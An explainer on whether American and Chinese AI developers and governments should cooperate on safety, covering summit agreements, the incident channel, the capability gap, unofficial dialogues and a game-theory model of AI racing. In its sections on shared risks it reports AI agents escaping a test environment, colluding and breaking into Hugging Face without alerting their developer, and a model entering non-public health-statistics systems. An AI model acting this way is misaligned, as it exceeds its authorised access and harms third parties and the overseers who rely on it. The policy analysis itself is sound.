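# Should American and Chinese AI developers cooperate on safety? The case for and against US-China AI dialogue

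## What safety cooperation between the United States and China would involve

Safety cooperation between the United States and China means any joint step that reduces the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), from a conversation between officials to a treaty limiting what either country may build. Companies in the two countries develop the world's most capable AI systems. Both governments want the technology's commercial and military advantages, and both say they take its dangers seriously. In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to open government-to-government talks on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. People disagree about whether the two countries should go further, and some critics regard any cooperation on AI with a rival as a security risk.

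### Companies and governments

The debate often merges the question of whether the governments should cooperate with the question of whether the companies should, but a person can answer the two differently. Someone may want a crisis line between Washington and Beijing and still object to OpenAI's researchers sharing their methods with a Chinese competitor. It is also possible to expect nothing from diplomacy but see no harm in engineers comparing tests.

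States and companies also have different reasons to cooperate. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that rival states work together on strategic technology to handle risks that neither can manage alone, to make each other's behaviour more predictable, or to share costs. Companies have commercial reasons, such as filling different places in the same supply chain or keeping their products compatible with a foreign market.

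A frontier developer (a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability) decides how to test a model and when to release it. Binding the developer's competitors, changing trade rules and speaking for the military are up to a government, which often depends on the company for the facts. When an AI system goes wrong, its developer will usually know first, so a channel between governments can't carry a warning until the developer reports the problem. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) identify the absence of private companies as a gap in the American proposal for such a channel.

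### Forms of cooperation, from least to most demanding

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and pursue it separately, and collaboration, in which they work together. When the parties are rivals, it also helps to rank forms of cooperation by how much each side must reveal or give up.

Dialogue is the least demanding form of cooperation. In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Experts, former officials and companies also hold unofficial dialogues, which do not commit any government to anything.

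Incident warnings require more of a government, because it has to admit that something has gone wrong, perhaps before it understands what. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced an agreement on an incident channel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism would need named contacts, a shared way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Sun thinks the two sides only have to accept that they are vulnerable to the same things, even if they don't yet trust each other. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure, because it lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces or technology.

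The next form of cooperation is exchanging testing methods. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington expected the two sides to swap best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Allies already work together on testing. In July 2026 the American and British government institutes for AI safety jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. The exchange is harder between rivals because a good test for weapons-related knowledge can itself contain sensitive information.

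In joint research, specialists from both countries work on the same project. This is ordinary at universities. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Governments have also done joint research on a more dangerous subject. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for checking compliance with nuclear agreements.

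Common release standards would affect the companies' business decisions. Two decisions from 2026 show what a standard would have to cover. The American developer Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could construct sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The Chinese developer Z.ai faced a similar problem with its model GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it, but later published them. Each company followed its own rule, whereas a common standard would set the test, the score at which a developer must hold back, and the conditions for release.

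Mutual limits are the most demanding form of cooperation. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This restricts one use of AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever models they like. A limit on development, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs or an agreed slowdown, would require each side to give up far more, and each would want a way to verify that the other was complying.

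The ranking is rough. American and Chinese professors had been writing papers together for years before their governments agreed on a warning line, and the nuclear statement came almost two years before that line. The participants and the subject can matter as much as the form of cooperation.

### The risks said to be shared

AI-assisted cyberattack is the risk with the most evidence behind it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. People in both countries rely on much of the same software, so a flaw in it exposes both. In July, by contrast, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, it failed to achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the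 most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. By December, AISI had found that the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Biological misuse means that a model helps someone make or spread a pathogen, and an epidemic would not stay in the country where it began. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The same model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The evidence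 for this risk is less direct, because refusal rates do not establish how much the answers would help a person without a laboratory or training.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The closest recent case involved OpenAI, a leading American developer. In July 2026, some 700 of its agents, AI programs that act on their own over many steps, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The escape fell far short of loss of control, but OpenAI did not intend it, and the same failure could happen to a Chinese developer.

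The same incident illustrates the fear of military miscalculation. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack from an American company's systems and would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. Even an AI that isn't powerful could cause this kind of misreading if it acted faster than the two governments could reach each other. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

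The two countries do not share all four risks in the same way. Neither government gains from an epidemic or from an AI system that escapes its developer, but a state may want a cyberattack tool for its own intelligence services while fearing its use by criminals.

### Chips, copying and open weights

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Export controls are the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services to China. Bucknall and colleagues describe the chip rules as an explicit attempt to protect an American advantage in AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept the chip rules out of the September 2026 talks on incident warnings.

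Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can cheaply copy some of the other model's abilities. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access. Publishing weights can suit a company that is short of compute, because other organisations can then run the model on their own machines, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Once weights are published, users can strip out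 the model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. One company's release therefore changes what criminals everywhere can do, regardless of any agreement between the two governments.

### The developers and the distance between them

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 169 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The main Chinese developers include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

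The gap between the countries is often measured by how long ago the best closed models, which are American, performed as well as the best Chinese open-weight model does now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at about three months, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that places models of different dates on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December 2026. The best public model on that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The size of the gap depends partly on the date of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Measured on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, the gap was 52 days.

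Epoch AI's figure for the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months, about twice as long, but it describes a different model at an earlier date. In October, before Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on this index come from only a few tests. AISI's December result suggests a slightly shorter lag for the newer Kimi, roughly five months, since Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November.

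The size of the lag also depends on the skill tested. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the general lag at an average of four months and the lag in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly at about seven. The lag can be smaller in cybersecurity than overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model from December 2025 but similar in cyber capability to one from February 2026.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, on another Artificial Analysis score, the model ranked above every American model except Claude Opus 5.5 at its release.

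Most estimates from 2026 put the gap at three to seven months. They cover only publicly available models, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Kimi.

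### Three positions

Some people want the two countries to cooperate now. In *Before the first AI crisis*, for instance, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Others oppose cooperation because they think working with a rival on AI poses unacceptable risks to national security. A third group wants the United States to secure a lead first and then negotiate from that position. Bessent, who speaks for the American side in the dialogue, has stressed the importance of that lead, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

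## What the two governments have agreed since 2023

American and Chinese presidents have met six times since November 2023, and AI came up at every meeting. Officials have also held two publicly known sessions on AI, in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026. These meetings have not produced a jointly signed text on AI. The two governments published separate accounts after each summit, so it matters whether a commitment appears in both.

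### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems. China's foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Neither account included a date or an agenda for the talks.

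The first session took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department met in Geneva with a Chinese delegation led by a foreign ministry diplomat. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither side was likely to act on the other's complaint, and neither announced a second session. The governments cooperated more easily that year on two non-binding resolutions at the United Nations General Assembly. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use the technology.

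The firmest commitment on record is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included it in their summaries of the meeting. The presidents did not define human control or offer any way to verify it. Neither country was known to be planning to let a machine decide whether to launch, so both probably gave up little by making the promise.

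### The gap, and the Beijing summit

Biden left office two months later. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Trump and Xi first met after Trump's return to office in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and dealt mainly with tariffs and rare earths. In China's account, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, alongside telecoms fraud and infectious disease. The White House summary covered trade but not AI cooperation.

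No official AI talks followed Busan either. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years after Geneva without holding such talks again. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University that takes part in unofficial talks with Americans.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could construct cyberattacks on its own, changed attitudes toward talks in the spring of 2026. Officials described quiet discussions, held before Trump's trip to Beijing, about reviving talks on an emergency channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* attributes those discussions to alarm in both capitals over the model. Sullivan also thought the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

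Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, as Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) noted. Bessent was the first to mention an AI dialogue, and the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). The two sides' emphasis differed from the start. American officials had been talking about an emergency channel, whereas Guo's statement, as Xinhua carried it, was about promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the common welfare, and didn't mention incidents.

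Neither government said who would meet, or when, and Lim and Kok report that the two sides did not formalise the dialogue in May. The summit's more concrete results were boards for trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* noted that the Board of Trade seemed to be for "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude AI and advanced chips. It also found that the White House had listed rare earths among the results while China's main account did not name them, so the two governments' accounts differed on more than AI.

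Chinese specialists expected little more than this. *China US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that a Tsinghua scholar called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and proposed narrower work, including exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the United States proposed a similar way to communicate about incidents.

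### New York and Washington

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

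China's commerce ministry gave a fuller account four days later. A spokesman said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier AI session in Geneva, while the new dialogue falls to the officials who negotiate tariffs. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

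One advantage of the move is that Bessent and He meet often and report to presidents who care about trade. But it also exposes the AI talks to tariff disputes, and neither a finance minister nor a trade negotiator commands the agencies that would have to judge whether a cyberattack was deliberate.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. As the summit closed, Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China released its own list the next day. Both governments reported a dialogue and an incident channel, but in separate announcements. Kelly and colleagues were right in the sense that the presidents did not sign a joint agreement on AI.

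The seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains two AI measures. One is a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The other is a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". A related promise below the list is that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

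The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two presidents had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses only "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which don't yet exist, while the Trump administration uses it for advanced AI in general. The difference would matter if one side argued that the arrangement didn't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

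China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also said that the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That sounds broader than a warning line, but it commits neither government to a specific action. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs. Analysts in the article saw the summit's value in its new working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating.

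### What is known about the incident channel

Bessent expects each government to use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

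The threshold for warning the other government is hard to set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a system that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the system had been Chinese, an American official applying Bessent's national security test might have decided that health statistics did not qualify. But the Chinese list refers simply to "AI incidents", which would plainly include the intrusion, so officials in Beijing would have expected a warning.

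The two governments have not said whether the channel will connect finance ministries, cyber agencies or armed forces, or whether anyone will be on duty at night. Staffing determines how fast a message gets through and whether the person who receives it can act on it. A trade official in Beijing who got a call at 3 a.m. about an uncontrolled AI agent in a power company's network would have to find someone who could understand the technical details, and probably someone in the military too.

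A government told that an incident was an accident might have no obligations in return, or it might have to reply, pause before retaliating, or share records of what it has seen on its own networks. It also has to decide whether to trust the message, since a state could pass off a deliberate intrusion as a runaway model. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

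Some of this vagueness may reflect haste. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to start by defining major risk and serious loss of control, and then to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a side fails to report. That last demand goes further than anything Bessent has described in public, but it comes from a commentator, and Chinese negotiators may not have made it.

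A reporting deadline would also have to apply to developers, because if it starts only when a government learns of an incident, a company can delay the warning by not telling the government.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described American hopes for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and to discuss keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, whose interests Bessent said would not always coincide. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary from September had listed neither testing before release nor human authority over decisions as subjects for the dialogue.

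Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two different wordings from Bessent in the same interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing its target or an air-defence battery firing at a missile, where people may have only seconds to react. The second might cover neither, depending on what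 "major" means. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used for nuclear weapons in Lima, because an officer who approves a software-generated list of targets without having time to read it is still involved.

The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report mentions no military decisions, although it includes an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The term "super intelligence" appears once, where Trump proposes cooperation on it along with farm products and energy.

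Bessent may have interpreted Xi's general remark as a statement about military AI, or the presidents may have said more in private than Beijing wanted to publish. In either case, only the American government has reported this promise, whereas both governments reported the nuclear commitment of 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the promise, it is best treated as an American report of what Xi accepted.

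### Trump's resistance to rules and Xi's call for coordination

Trump's agreement to a dialogue has not softened his opposition to restrictions on AI. ABC News reported in September that he had resisted calls to slow AI development because a slowdown would help China catch up. When he and Xi agreed on the alert system that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

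Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, by contrast, leaned towards coordination, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted to bring more countries into the discussion. But Xi did not name a rule that China would accept either, at least in the published account. The overlap between the two leaders' positions is fairly small, and the 2026 agreements fall within it. A warning line and an exchange of testing methods don't slow any American company down, and they let China take part as an equal without giving up anything it is building.

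### The November session and Miami

Neither government appears to have announced that the November session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month. It may have happened quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. By comparison, the Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. More than two weeks after Shenzhen there was still no similar announcement about AI. A delay therefore seems more likely than a secret meeting, and the details of the incident channel have probably been delayed too.

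The next opportunity is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). In July, Patrick (2026) had already reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States was hollowing out the G20's own agenda and treating the summit as a setting for a meeting between the two presidents.

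Trade will limit the time available for AI there. The two governments have not completed the tariff cuts they have discussed since May, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the presidents turn to AI, the simplest sign of progress would be a Chinese statement that repeats what Bessent said about military decisions, or a published description of how the incident channel works.

### The unofficial dialogues

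Scientists, former officials and think tanks kept talking during the two years when the governments did not. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at universities and think tanks, where experts from both countries discuss shared dangers and possible responses.

The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked states to create authorities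 that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that others could verify. These statements are far more specific than anything the two governments have said, partly because it is easier to be specific about commitments that someone else would have to carry out.

Other talks deal more directly with security policy. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass of Brookings and R. David Edelman, a former White House official, draw on seven years of a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. They stress the value of continuing such talks despite strategic competition and identify AI-enabled cyber and biological threats as shared concerns. The Chinese partner in that dialogue is the Tsinghua centre where Xiao and Sun Chenghao work, so some of the scholars who comment on the official talks have spent years discussing the same questions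 with Americans.

Another dialogue, on the digital economy, covers chips and telecoms as well as AI. In October 2025 its participants agreed on recommendations to both governments and discussed proposals for more government-to-government communication, according to *Consensus Agreement* (2025) from the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR). Bessent addressed the committee a year later.

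It is hard to show that the unofficial talks changed policy, though the order of events is suggestive. Two years before the presidents agreed on an incident channel, the scientists at Venice wanted authorities that could respond to AI incidents, and the digital economy group was discussing official contacts seven months before the Beijing summit. But officials may have reached the same ideas on their own, since a hotline is an obvious proposal to make to a rival. Officials themselves attributed the change in 2026 to Mythos, and Sullivan's account suggests that years of expert discussion and his own advice had not been enough to interest the new administration. Once it did become interested, the talks could offer people on both sides who already knew each other and had proposals ready.

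## The case for cooperating

Supporters of safety cooperation include former American diplomats, Chinese security scholars and philosophers, and their reasons differ. Some worry about harms that would reach both countries wherever they began. Others think that racing makes a disaster or a war more likely. Former US officials value talks for what they reveal about China. A more modest argument is that some useful steps need so little trust that even rivals can take them. These arguments support different amounts of cooperation. Fear of a race supports limits on development, whereas a wish to learn about China justifies little more than regular meetings.

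### Harms that cross borders

A person with a capable model might engineer a pathogen or attack a hospital network from anywhere. In the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) conclude that neither country gains from a race in which a model from either one could cause a catastrophe in both. They think Chinese models have especially weak safeguards. US government researchers found that common tricks for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from one DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models.

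The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is good evidence that serious incidents also start in the United States. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a very hard cybersecurity test and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 worked together instead, and more than half of those joined the attack. Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most continued. Investigators found none that had alerted OpenAI. So a Chinese government that wants to protect its own networks has reason to care how OpenAI runs its tests.

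In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du conclude from the incident that both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Washington can act on that interest, they say, without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who also commented on the incident channel, would like the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

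Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought its written rules close to those of Europe and North America. The case shows that Beijing will adopt foreign safety norms under some conditions, but it was an easy case because the experiment gave China no military or commercial advantage, so the government lost little by banning it.

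The two countries can face the same danger without needing to work together, since each could test its own models. Cooperation helps when one government has information the other needs, as with a runaway agent, or when a model released in one country undoes the other's precautions.

### The security dilemma

When a state arms to defend itself, its neighbour sees the weapons but can't be sure of the motive, and may arm in response. Both can end up less safe even though neither planned to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. AI probably makes it worse, because governments can count missiles but have only rough measures of what a rival's AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two states might each believe they are the stronger one and go to war expecting to win.

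Critics apply the idea to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Early in 2025 Amodei cited DeepSeek's progress as a reason to further restrict China's access to chips. In a September 2026 essay he called the prospect of China pulling ahead a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else, as Lim and Kok reported. Amodei sees keeping China behind as a defence against an authoritarian state. His critics answer that officials in Beijing will see a rival trying to hold their country down, and will spend more and disclose less. Americans would then take China's response as proof that the warnings were right. Many in China believe that American talk of security conceals a plan to contain their country's development, according to an article in China-US Focus.

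The criticism is partly right, because Amodei's arguments for chip controls give Beijing a reason to speed up. But the September essay also called for a slowdown to improve safety, so it did not advocate an unrestrained race. The security dilemma assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. If China would use a lead to coerce other countries, American restraint would not remove the danger.

### Close races and preventive war

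*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that DeepSeek's release of its r1 model in January 2025 was a reason for the two countries to cooperate, though many Americans took it as a reason to race harder. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is at the starting line, but if both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race.

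An AI race has no fixed end point, and a lead may grow if better AI speeds up work on its successor. Goldstein and Salib accept that this makes further investment worthwhile for a country that is far ahead. But they argue that when the two countries are nearly tied, each extra investment brings little advantage and the rival can match it.

It is debatable whether a gap of a few months counts as a tie. It may matter little if progress is steady, but it could decide the outcome if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. The footrace analogy also supports a truce least when the leader is far ahead, so someone who thinks export controls can widen the American lead could accept the analogy and still want to race.

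A race can also start a war before anyone wins it. Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) argues that the country that falls behind has a strong reason to attack while it still can, because it expects its rival to become permanently dominant. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why this might not happen: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But they think the danger would rise sharply if one country could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. The two countries already have a possible cause of war in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

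The link between racing and accidents is easier to defend, because developers in a hurry have less time for safety work and keep more of what they know secret. Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

### The race as a game

Some invented payoffs make the incentives clearer. Suppose that a disaster is worth 0 to each country, losing the race 10, sharing the benefits of AI 55, and winning 100. If either country races, a disaster hits both with probability *r*. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, so it expects 100(1 − *r*), while its rival expects 10(1 − *r*). If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each expects 55(1 − *r*).

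| What the countries do | Payoffs at *r* = 0.1 | Payoffs at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 55 each | 55 each |
| One races alone | 90 for the racer, 9 for the other | 50 for the racer, 5 for the other |
| Both race | 49.5 each | 27.5 each |

When the risk is 0.1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 90 instead of 55 if the rival holds back, and 49.5 instead of 9 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 49.5 each, although each would get 55 if both held back.

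When the risk is 0.5, a country facing a restrained rival gets 55 by holding back and 50 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stops alone falls from 27.5 to 5. Each country wants to hold back if the other will, so the outcome depends on whether they can assure each other that they will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the competition for superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma.

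The assurance has to be strong. At a risk of 0.5, holding back is the better choice for a country only if it is more than about 82% confident that its rival will hold back too. At a risk of 0.7, about 35% confidence is enough. This is why people who favour limits care so much about verification.

With these payoffs, mutual restraint is stable only if the risk exceeds 0.45, and few experts would put it that high. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that cooperation may also reduce the chance of military escalation, which would make sharing more valuable. If sharing were worth 70, the threshold would fall to 0.3. The value placed on disaster matters even more. A payoff of 0 makes disaster only slightly worse than losing, which is odd if disaster means human extinction. Changing only the disaster payoff,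 to −500, would make restraint stable above a risk of 0.075.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study this second question with a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They fix the risk from racing at 15% and vary the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires. By the model's formulas, pausing is then the best response to a rival's pause if the harm exceeds about 1.6, but it is the best response to a racing rival only if the harm exceeds about 8.9. Between those figures, each country does best to pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Below 1.6, both countries race.

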